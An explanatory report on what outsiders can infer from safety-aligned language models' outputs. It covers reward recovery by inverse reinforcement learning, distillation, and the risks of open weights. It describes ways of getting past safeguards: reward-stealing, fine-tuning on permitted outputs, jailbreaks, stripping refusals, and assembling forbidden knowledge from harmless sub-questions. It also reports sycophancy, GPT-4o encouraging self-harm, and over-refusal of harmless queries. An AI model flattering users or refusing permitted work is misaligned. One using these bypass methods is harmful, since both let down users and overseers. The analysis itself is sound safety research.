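# What outsiders can learn from the outputs of safety-aligned language models, and what this means for open weights

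## Aligned models, open weights and what an outsider can observe

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The companies behind the most capable models train them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Some companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access to its answers. Others publish the model so that anyone can download, run and change it.

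Someone who collects enough of a model's answers may be able to infer the preferences it learned in training, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. They may also use the answers to train a second model, which is called distillation. Both possibilities affect how much a company protects by keeping a model private, and what a freely downloadable model can become after its release.

### From base model to aligned model

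The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, and developers set them by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes an enormous collection of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make correct predictions more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information about subjects such as law or Portuguese grammar but only continues text plausibly. If it is given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions.

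Post-training turns the base model into an aligned model. Developers usually start by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, in this case good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Theorists express this trade-off as a short formula in which the aligned model is the base model reweighted by the reward. If raters give low ratings to answers that help with a crime and high ratings to polite refusals, the model learns to refuse such requests.

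Developers normally keep the reward model to themselves, so users see only its effects. It also does not exactly match the developer's written policy. Bengio and colleagues call human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour, and one known result is sycophancy, the tendency of trained models to flatter the user. An outsider who reconstructed the preference behind a model's answers would recover what the training rewarded, including flattery.

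Refusal training also leaves most of the model's knowledge intact. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that developers find it hard to remove later. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, so that the boundary between answering and refusing can shift. The company sets a more cautious boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, although the model has the same knowledge whichever user is asking.

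### Refusals and classifiers

A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights. Providers combine them with classifiers, which are separate programs that read the prompt, the answer or both, and block the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its model Claude to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons, and adds classifiers for cases where a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the safeguards) defeats the training.

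*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the extra layer cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's own tests. It also required 23.7% more computing and made the system refuse slightly more harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that needs less computing. A light check reads the model's internal activity as it writes and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which looks at the question and answer together. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% and the refusal rate on harmless queries at 0.05%, measured over a month of real traffic. Its testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they measure whether harmful exchanges get through, not what someone could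 do with exchanges that are individually harmless.

Customers therefore interact with a system, which can have several layers. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later detection of abuse as the parts of its approach. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 went to everyone else. The system routes certain Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or model distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, from September, also describes one model in two configurations.

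A refusal may come from the model's training or from a classifier, and a weak answer may come from a different model. These cases can be hard to tell apart from the text alone, which makes it harder to infer a model's preferences from its behaviour, because only a refusal that comes from training reflects the preference that training put into the model.

### Levels of access

How much an outsider can infer depends on what the provider returns. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies what a provider might return to outside evaluators, who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The table adapts this classification to outsiders in general.

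| Level of access | What the outsider receives | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (output-only access) | Answers to chosen prompts | What the system does on the prompts tried and, with repetition, how often |
| Text with token probabilities | The answer, plus the model's numerical probabilities for possible next words or word pieces | How near the model came to answering differently |
| Reasoning traces | The intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer | The steps behind an answer, and often whether a poor answer reflects refusal or lack of skill |
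| Fine-tuning access | The means to train a copy that the provider still hosts | Abilities and tendencies that ordinary prompts fail to bring out |
| Full weights | The parameters themselves | All of the above, plus the model's internal calculations, on a copy that the outsider controls |

The access in one row does not always include the access in the rows above it. A provider can show reasoning traces and withhold probabilities, or the reverse. Charnock and colleagues count traces as part of black-box access, in which an outsider sees outputs but no internals, and put both probabilities and fine-tuning in a middle, "grey-box" category. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, which is near the top of the table, as typical of current third-party evaluations.

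Moving from the first row to the second, from sampled answers to token probabilities, makes a refusal rate much easier to estimate. Suppose a model refuses a borderline question 98 times in 100. An evaluator who asks it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing only refusals (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67), and could easily conclude that the model always refuses. Estimating the remaining 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point would take nearly 800 answers to that one question. With token probabilities, a few queries give a fair approximation, because the probabilities of the opening words indicate how likely the model is to refuse. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that probabilities let evaluators estimate the spread of a model's behaviour directly, whereas sampling covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. They also warn that these probabilities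 can reveal details of a model's size and design. Assessing a claim that "outputs" reveal something therefore requires knowing which outputs its authors had.

Reasoning traces also help outsiders tell whether a model that refuses a request could have answered it. A sound plan in the trace shows that it could have, though it probably could not if its reasoning is confused. Traces are good training data for other models, which is partly why providers often hide or summarise them.

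Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. The weights do not contain the reward model either, so someone who has every parameter of an aligned model still has to infer what its developer rewarded.

### What changes when the weights are public

People can use a hosted model only through its provider, which can check who its customers are, watch for abuse, close accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored an earlier version. OpenAI cannot replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, in this way. Casper and colleagues, who draw this comparison, put the model's downloads at over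 3 million a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but the other copies will still work.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has complete control over the model. They can switch off filters that the developer ships with it. They can also remove trained refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of altered text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

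*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that after a release developers can neither monitor how people use the model nor trace misuse back to its source. This claim is somewhat more credible because one of the framework's two sponsors, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models itself. The framework also stresses that an open release cannot be reversed, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

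Open release can still be the right choice. Researchers can study a downloaded model in ways that an API (the interface through which customers' software sends prompts and receives answers) does not allow. Organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their own premises, and speakers of languages that the large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the danger from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

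That last condition assumes that a developer can measure a model's capability before release and then rely on the measurement.

### Willingness and ability

Distillation is one reason to doubt that. Someone sends prompts to a teacher, usually a stronger model, collects its answers, and adjusts a student model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In its simplest form, this requires only text, so a closed model can be the teacher as long as it answers. An open-weight model is a convenient student because anyone who has the weights can train it as they like.

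Distillation can be cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 examples from leading models were enough to fine-tune a highly capable student. They also mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the output of its reasoning model R1 to improve DeepSeek-V3, reportedly for around $10,000. That figure excludes the cost of V3's pre-training, which had already supplied most of the model's knowledge. Because distillation requires a teacher, it cannot by itself push the best models further, but it does spread their capabilities to weaker models, which sometimes have other owners.

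Judging whether this matters for safety requires distinguishing a model's willingness from its ability. Willingness is how readily the model answers a request instead of refusing, and the term does not imply that the model has a will. Ability is how good the answer is when the model gives one. Evaluators often have trouble telling the two apart, because a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge or may have it and refuse to answer. Charnock and colleagues recommend access to reasoning traces and to versions of the model without refusal training, partly to determine which explanation is correct. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a benchmark for terrorist misuse that similarly distinguishes a model's disposition from the practical help it would give.

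A well-guarded closed model can carry out harmful requests but refuses them. An open model with its refusals removed complies but is usually less capable. The gap may be small, since in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Evidence about what outputs reveal concerns either a model's capability or its tendency to refuse, and it is easy to misread a result about capability as one about refusal.

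In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim that an aligned model's behaviour is enough to recover a proxy reward, a usable estimate of the preference behind its refusals. Their test on a commercial model, however, relied on token probabilities that its API exposed. Even a perfect reconstruction of the preference would only show what a model is willing to do, and would not improve any model's abilities in areas such as chemistry. If the claim holds up, the main worry is therefore for closed models, where refusal training is one of the things that keep users from abilities the model already has. It would be less worrying for open models, since their holders can remove refusals without learning the preference behind them. An honest auditor might even welcome the method as a way to check what a company trained its model to value.

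Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, report that an open model can learn skills from a teacher's permitted answers and apply them to tasks the teacher would refuse, at least in part and in the one field they tested. The safeguards described above would not prevent this even if they worked perfectly, because each question and each answer is harmless in itself. Any harm would arise later, from a different model running on someone else's computer.

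In practice, a model's ability and its willingness to answer are hard to separate. Tse and colleagues point to findings that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A student model that gives more dangerous answers after distillation may therefore have become more capable, or may only have stopped refusing. An experiment meant to measure ability has to hold willingness fixed, because otherwise a change in either could explain the result.

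## What outputs reveal in theory

Willingness and ability have separate theories. The theory of willingness uses a formula that relates an aligned model's behaviour to the reward behind its training, so an outsider can in principle infer the reward from the behaviour. The theory of ability leaves out rewards and measures how much more confident a reader becomes in a dangerous conclusion after reading harmless answers. Neither theory needs much mathematics, but someone must already know a lot before the mathematics applies.

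### The formula for an aligned model

Let x be a prompt, y a possible answer, and π(y|x) the probability that a model π gives answer y to prompt x. R(x,y) is the reward, meaning the reward model's score for that answer. For each prompt, alignment training looks for the model π that maximises

(average of R(x,y) over π's own answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the base model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over π's answers. It equals zero when the two models behave identically and is positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the base model.

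One model solves this problem exactly:

π_aligned(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) over all possible answers y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results.

The proof starts by rewriting the term inside the average, R − β·log(π/π_base), as −β·log(π/(π_base·exp(R/β))). Since π_base·exp(R/β) equals Z(x)·π_aligned, the whole objective becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_aligned). The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_aligned and negative for every other model, so π_aligned maximizes the objective.

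Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took this solution from earlier work and rearranged it. Taking logarithms gives

R(x,y) = β · log(π_aligned(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

They rearranged the equation to use it in training. Their method adjusts a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the method in the same way. An outsider who never saw the training can also use the equation. If they know how likely an answer is under the aligned model and under the base model, the ratio gives the answer's reward, except for a term that depends only on the prompt.

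Suppose the base model refuses a request with probability 0.2 and complies with probability 0.8, while the aligned model refuses with probability 0.98 and complies with probability 0.02. The natural log-ratio is log(0.98/0.2) = 1.59 for refusing and log(0.02/0.8) = −3.69 for complying. The Z(x) term is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction, so the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for complying by 5.28β. Equivalently, training raised the odds of refusal from 0.25 to 49, a 196-fold change, and the natural logarithm of 196 is 5.28.

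The outsider still cannot determine the size of the preference without knowing β. Developers often fit reward models on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. If β is 1, the difference is 5.28, which implies that raters preferred the refusal 99.5% of the time. If β is 0.1, the difference is 0.53, which implies that they preferred it only 63% of the time. In both cases the trained model refuses this request 98 times in 100, so a high refusal rate does not by itself show strong moral conviction.

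The base model matters just as much. If it had already refused 90% of the time, the same aligned behaviour would imply a reward difference of only 1.69β, because training would have changed less. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a fine-tuned model rather than the raw pretrained one, as Rafailov and colleagues note, and the fine-tuning examples may include polite refusals. An outsider who divides by the raw pretrained model's probabilities therefore gets the reward plus the effect of the fine-tuning. For a closed model, outsiders normally have access to neither the pretrained model nor the fine-tuned one.

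The formula assumes that training reached the exact optimum, which no real training run does, but the inversion still yields a reward for any model π that gives every answer some probability. If we define the reward as β·log(π/π_base) and put it into the formula, Z(x) equals 1 and π is the optimum. Even a model that nobody trained on a reward therefore has an implied reward. This reward describes how training changed the model's behaviour, and it need not match anything the developer wrote down or intended. It becomes interesting as a preference only if it predicts what the model does on prompts not used in the calculation, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

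### Many rewards for one behaviour

The general problem is older than language models. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) studied how to infer a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, and identified every reward function for which a given way of behaving is optimal. That set is large, and it always includes the reward that gives zero to everything, since all behaviours are equally good under it. Researchers call this problem degeneracy. More data does not solve it, because the unwanted rewards fit the data perfectly.

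For aligned language models, there is less ambiguity. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal model if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 7 from every answer to another would not change the optimal model. So an outsider with perfect knowledge of both models and of β can rank the answers to a single prompt and calculate the differences in reward between them. Even then, the outsider cannot compare rewards across prompts, such as whether the developer's reward model gave a higher score to refusing help with fraud than to refusing help with arson.

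*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) maps this kind of ambiguity for many sources of data. The paper studies an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions. A language model fits this description if the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. For each source of data, the paper groups all the rewards that would have produced exactly the same data, so even unlimited data from that source cannot distinguish between rewards in the same group.

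They found, counterintuitively, that an observer learns less about an agent's reward if the agent is perfectly optimal than if it makes mistakes at a regular rate. From the optimal agent, the observer learns which actions are best but little about how much better they are. An agent that makes mistakes chooses a slightly worse action often and a much worse one rarely, so the observer can work out the differences from how often it chooses each action. In the earlier example, an outsider could calculate the figure of 5.28β because the model complied in 2% of cases. If the model had refused every time, the outsider would have learned only that refusing scores higher.

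For agents of this softer kind, Skalse and colleagues show that behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first makes no practical difference here, because it concerns environments where chance decides the next state, whereas a language model's next state is just the old text plus the chosen word. The second, potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number to each state and adds the change in that number to the reward at every step. Over a whole answer these additions cancel, apart from the number assigned to the prompt, so the total reward is again uncertain by a term that depends only on the prompt. Within an answer they do not cancel, so an outsider may learn that training penalised the answer without being able to tell which word caused the penalty.

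How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the outsider wants to do. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating the ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward in the group gives the same result. An outsider who wants to predict which of two answers to a prompt a model prefers can ignore the prompt-only term, but an auditor who wants to know whether a company weighted political neutrality above privacy cannot ignore it, because that comparison may involve different prompts. In this respect, reward recovery is better suited to imitating or steering a model than to finding out what its makers care about.

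The theorems also assume unlimited data, a known β, and behaviour that follows the assumed rule. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption seldom holds exactly. They add that no guarantee holds when the recovered reward is applied to situations very different from those in the data, and that the result then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to small language models and lists the same ambiguity among its findings.

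### Maximum entropy, and the missing base model

If many reward functions fit the observed behavior, a method has to choose among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a principle for choosing, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later variant of it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

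The method works with features, which are measurable properties of an answer such as its length or whether it is a refusal. It considers every probability distribution over answers whose average features match those of the observed answers. From these it picks the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread: −Σ P(y)·log P(y). The idea is to assume nothing that the data do not force. The winning distribution always has the form

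P(y) = exp(θ·φ(y)) / Z

where φ(y) is the list of features, θ is a list of weights and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weighted sum θ·φ(y) serves as the recovered reward. To find the weights, an algorithm raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the observed answers than in the fitted distribution, lowers the weight of any feature that is less common, and repeats until the averages agree.

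This selects one reward from many candidates, but only by convention. The selected reward is no more likely to be the developer's just because it is the least committal.

A more specific trouble arises with language models. The maximum-entropy distribution contains exp(reward) and nothing else, whereas the aligned model contains exp(R/β) multiplied by π_base. If the features are rich enough to fit the aligned model perfectly, the recovered reward has to absorb the missing factor:

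recovered reward = log π_base(y|x) + R(x,y)/β + a constant

The extra term is large whenever the base model gives an answer high probability, so the recovered reward mixes fluency with safety. In the earlier example, a fit with a single feature, "is a refusal", has to reproduce a refusal rate of 98%, which gives that feature a weight of log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. The correct difference, in units of β, was 5.28. The fit is too low by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 because the base model complied 80% of the time.

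This error can reverse the ranking when answers are more varied. Suppose the model can also give a clumsy refusal that is as safe and as well rewarded as the usual one, but that the base model is a thousand times less likely to write. Alignment preserves that ratio because both refusals earn the same reward. A fit that ignores the base model therefore scores the clumsy refusal log(1000) = 6.91 below the usual one and 3.02 below compliance, so the recovered reward ranks helping with the harmful request above refusing it clumsily.

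Qian and colleagues start from the aligned-model formula but leave the base factor out of their maximum-entropy model. However, their training procedure starts from a pretrained model, which partly restores that factor.

The remedy is to compare the aligned model with another model. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a classifier to distinguish a set of model demonstrations from another model's answers, and use its output as a reward. For an ideal classifier, the log-odds that an answer came from the first source equal the log of the ratio of the two sources' probabilities for that answer. If the sources were an aligned model and its own base, this would be R/β minus log Z(x), the quantity needed for the inversion. If the comparison model comes from another family, the result also contains log(π_base/π_other), which reflects every difference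 between the two companies' pretrained models, including style and vocabulary. The classifier is also limited to differences that its features capture.

Their experiments give some idea of how much a good classifier can fall short as a reward. Their classifier, which used eight features, separated demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 from answers by the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b quite well. It ranked a random demonstration above a random answer 83% of the time for demonstrations addressed to adults and 91% for those addressed to children. The researchers then used it to choose the best of 16 gpt-oss-20b answers to the same prompt, and a judge preferred its choice to a random alternative in 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too alike for selection to help much, which may well be so. But telling two models apart is easier than ranking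 one model's answers, so a proxy reward that does the first well must also be shown to do the second.

### What samples cannot show

The analysis so far assumes that the outsider knows the aligned model's probabilities. Someone who sees only outputs has to estimate them by querying the model repeatedly, and these estimates are unreliable for rare answers.

If a model gives an answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, it takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. (The chance of missing it n times in a row is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% at n = 29,956.) Estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around a million samples. These rare answers matter because the formula uses a logarithm. If a model complies once in a million attempts instead of once in 10,000, the inferred reward difference shifts by 4.6β, nearly as much as the entire difference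 in the example.

If the rare answer never appears, the outsider can only put a lower bound on the reward difference. Suppose 1,000 attempts at the example's request had all produced refusals. With 95% confidence, the compliance rate is then below about 0.3%, and the reward difference is at least 7.2β. If further samples are also refusals, the lower bound rises slowly, but there is still no upper bound, so the difference could be 8β or 80β.

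These figures treat compliance as a single category. Counting samples is not a practical way to estimate the probability of a particular text. If each word of a 100-word answer had an even chance of coming next, that exact answer would have a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power 30, and nobody would see it twice. An outsider who has only samples must therefore group answers by features and trust the grouping. Token probabilities avoid this problem if the API reports them for every token in the answer, because multiplying them together gives the answer's probability directly. Wiliński and colleagues note that many closed models' APIs do not report these probabilities.

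The limit is most severe for a model that always refuses. A person who tries enough prompts can learn where it refuses, and so work out fairly well what the developer considered dangerous, but the samples reveal nothing about the answers the model withholds. In theory, an aligned model gives every possible answer some tiny probability, so infinite sampling would produce them all, but the withheld answers are absent from any real sample. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's behavior leaves the reward almost unconstrained in situations the agent never enters.

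Even a perfect reward function would not fill this gap, since it can only score an answer that someone has already written.

### When harmless answers add up

A model's knowledge can also escape through its answers to permitted questions. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a forbidden text, as with a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to know something and can use any text that helps. Refusals and filters may stop the first but not the second, because an inferential adversary never needs to ask a forbidden question.

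To measure the inferential adversary's success, they look at beliefs. Let q be a malicious question, a* its correct answer, and h the record of the adversary's exchanges with the model. If p(a*|q) is the adversary's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p(a*|h,q) the confidence afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

p(a*|h,q) · log( p(a*|h,q) / p(a*|q) )

The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since each is ninefold. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final confidence because only someone who ends up confident is dangerous. The first rise then scores 1.98 and the second 0.02. When a question has several forbidden answers, the leakage is the sum of their scores.

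Suppose a company has chosen one of four cities for a new office and has told its chatbot not to say which. The chatbot obeys, but it will say whether the office will be on the coast or in a capital, and whether staff will need to learn French. If each reply rules out one wrong city, a questioner's confidence in the right city rises from 1/4 to 1/3 after one reply, for a leakage of 0.10. After all three he is certain, and the leakage is 1.39, about fourteen times as much. A filter that examined each reply separately would have detected only three minor disclosures.

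Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organisations used to publish records with the names removed and assumed that this made people anonymous, until researchers identified individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details. This eventually led to differential privacy, a framework that limits how much a release can reveal about anyone, whatever else the reader knows. Glukhov and colleagues propose a similar limit for language models, which they call information censorship. It requires the expected leakage over k exchanges to stay below a chosen number ε, even for the worst choice of questions and the worst starting beliefs under consideration. The starting beliefs matter because the person asking the last question may already know the other parts of the answer. Leakage includes only movement towards forbidden answers, so exchanges that leave the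 adversary sure of something wrong and harmless don't count.

The paper also proves that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most k·ε plus a term for the dependence between them. Under some assumptions, that term is zero. A provider that wants to allow many questions while keeping total leakage low must therefore allow very little leakage per answer.

A technique borrowed from surveys on sensitive subjects shows what meeting such a limit would take. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is the permitted leakage per answer divided by the worst leakage any single answer could cause. Suppose the worst answer could leak 1.4 and the provider will accept 0.14 in total over ten questions. Each answer may then leak 0.014, so t is 1%. Honest customers would also get 1% of the usefulness they had before on every prompt,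 and no company could sell that. The proof also requires that the empty reply leak nothing, which is why the system has to blank its answers at random. Ordinary refusals fail this condition, because a chatbot that discusses three of the four cities but refuses to discuss the other reveals which city is the sensitive one.

The trade-off applies to every system that satisfies Glukhov and colleagues' limit, not only to this crude defence. They derive a ceiling on what an honest user can learn from an answer, which is ε plus one allowance for how far the user's question is separate from the malicious ones and another for information that points towards permissible conclusions. A person asking about sonnets loses almost nothing, but a chemistry student whose coursework overlaps with a forbidden topic loses most of what the model could have taught, because the student and the adversary need to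 know largely the same things. The legitimate users who lose most are those closest to the danger, and they are often the people whose work reduces it.

In a small experiment, two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters asked a larger model innocuous sub-questions and used the replies to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The larger model had a safety filter on its inputs and outputs, and the researchers chose multiple-choice questions that the filter flagged as unsafe. Average leakage ranged from 0.38 to 0.95, measured in natural logarithms, where moving from a one-in-four guess to certainty would score 1.39. A standard automated jailbreak, adapted to the same task, scored between 0.16 and 0.43 and triggered the filter more often. The indirect method did better in all four comparisons, but chance could easily explain the gap on chemistry questions with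 the 7-billion-parameter model (p = 0.32), so the paper's general claim of superiority is a little stronger than its results.

More important, the experiment measures a small model's confidence in the right option on a test. Picking the right option doesn't show an ability to use it, and the researchers themselves call the benchmark a proxy. The theory is also hard to apply. To enforce the limit, a provider would need a list of malicious questions, a list of forbidden answers, and some idea of what its adversaries already believe, and it has none of these in complete form. The trade-off theorem is a persuasive argument that this kind of safety reduces usefulness, but it is much less help in deciding how to balance the two.

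The definition also fits some attackers better than others. Glukhov and colleagues have in mind someone who chooses a target, asks questions about it, and keeps the replies as notes to consult. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead trained an open model on permitted answers. Such a model may improve on questions that nobody had thought of when the answers were collected, and a limit based on a list of malicious questions would not account for that improvement.

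## Experiments that infer the training objective from outputs

The most direct test of reward recovery is to train a model on a known reward, give the recovery method only text, and compare its estimate with that reward. Joselowitz and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a single objective, reducing toxicity. Later teams used better methods and larger models. One of them, Qian and colleagues, applied the idea to refusals but could not check their estimate because they did not know the true reward.

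### Small models with a known reward

Joselowitz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. The models have 70 million and 410 million parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has nearly 300 times as many as the larger one. To recover the reward, the researchers took non-toxic text as examples of the trained model's output and toxic text as examples of its output before training. They then searched for a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher by a clear margin.

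The paper reports that the recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, although its abstract claims "up to 85%". The appendix's breakdown of results on 500 test sentences implies about 75% and 85%. The smaller model's reward missed half of the toxic sentences.

All of these figures measure agreement with the labels in a public dataset of comments. Agreement with the reward used to train the model was lower, at 72% of the test sentences for the 410-million-parameter model. This is not much better than calling every sentence non-toxic, which would have matched the true reward on about 64% of them. Some of the disagreement may only reflect different cutoffs between toxic and non-toxic, but on this measure the method recovered the general idea of toxicity better than the particular reward.

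Joselowitz and colleagues count it as a success that their recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the true reward did. This should worry an auditor, because a reconstruction that improves on the original must have got some of its information elsewhere. One obvious source is the frozen language model beneath the recovered reward's single trainable layer, since that model already had some representation of insults and slurs. The other is the labels. The successful runs used what the researchers call "perfect demonstrations", and the training rounds drew on a pool of 1,500 labelled sentences, so the labels may have contributed more than the trained model's own writing.

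The recovered reward could still be used for training. Joselowitz and colleagues trained fresh copies of the models on it and measured how often they produced toxic text. For the 70-million-parameter model, the rate fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as the 6.7% reached with the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% with the true reward. The second comparison shows very little, because even the true reward hardly changed that model.

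The recovery failed when the original training had failed. In one set of runs, reinforcement learning barely changed the toxicity of the models' text, so the method had no real contrast to learn from. The reward recovered from the smaller model then classified every sentence as non-toxic, and training on it produced a model more toxic than the one before any reinforcement learning. Similarly, in an earlier demonstration with one-adjective sentences, adding toxic examples made the recovered reward more precise, while adding more non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones made it worse. For the same reason, thousands of near-identical polite refusals would probably be poor material for recovering a reward.

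### Which of the candidate rewards is right

The ambiguity that theory predicts appeared even in this small setting. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the 70-million-parameter model's recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the versions they compared classified sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, others gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses, and two did little of either. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, which is reasonable for someone who wants a toxicity filter. But someone who wants to know what a company rewarded has no basis in the data for choosing among the eight.

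In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the choice of reward. The team, which overlaps with the earlier one, again compared a detoxified model's outputs with those of the model before training. Their method puts extra emphasis on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a wider margin between their scores. They report that the resulting rewards vary less from run to run, are closer to the true reward, and reduce toxicity nearly as well as the true reward when used to train a model.

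Their theorem is weaker than these experimental claims. It states that the extra demands always shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. But any reward that ranks the difficult pairs correctly can meet a demand for a wider margin if all its scores are multiplied by a large enough number, which leaves its rankings unchanged. If those pairs come from the data the method already had, the set can therefore shrink without ruling out any strict ranking of the answers that it previously allowed. The practical gains probably come from what the method focuses on during training.

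*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the aligned model with the same model before alignment (the base model), as the theory recommends. For each prompt, the method mixes one answer from the aligned model with several from the base model, and trains a scoring network to pick out the aligned model's answer. The base model's probabilities cancel in this procedure, so an answer doesn't score higher just for being fluent. The method uses only samples from the two models.

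They report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the reconstructed and true rewards in every configuration they tried. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. These models won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original models' answers, so they were about as good. One test case was a model that had learned to refuse too readily, which is more relevant to refusals than toxicity is.

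Beigi and colleagues wanted to find faults in a reward, such as a bonus for long answers. They split the reconstructed reward into separate features and looked for those that were unusually active in answers known to exploit the fault. They report a precision above 90% in detecting such answers. An auditor using this method would first need some examples of the fault. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have recovered the exact reward used in training, but say they only need one that explains how the model's behaviour changed, which is a sensible standard for finding faults.

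Both of these later studies required text from the model before alignment, which customers of a closed model usually cannot get.

### A reward from a closed model's answers

In July 2026, Wiliński and colleagues worked from a position closer to the customer's. Their method, PARED, derives a reward from demonstrations. In most of their experiments, these were answers they had bought from the closed model GPT-5.1. Their aim was benign: they wanted a smaller model to answer adults and children in suitably different ways, and a reward that a person could read.

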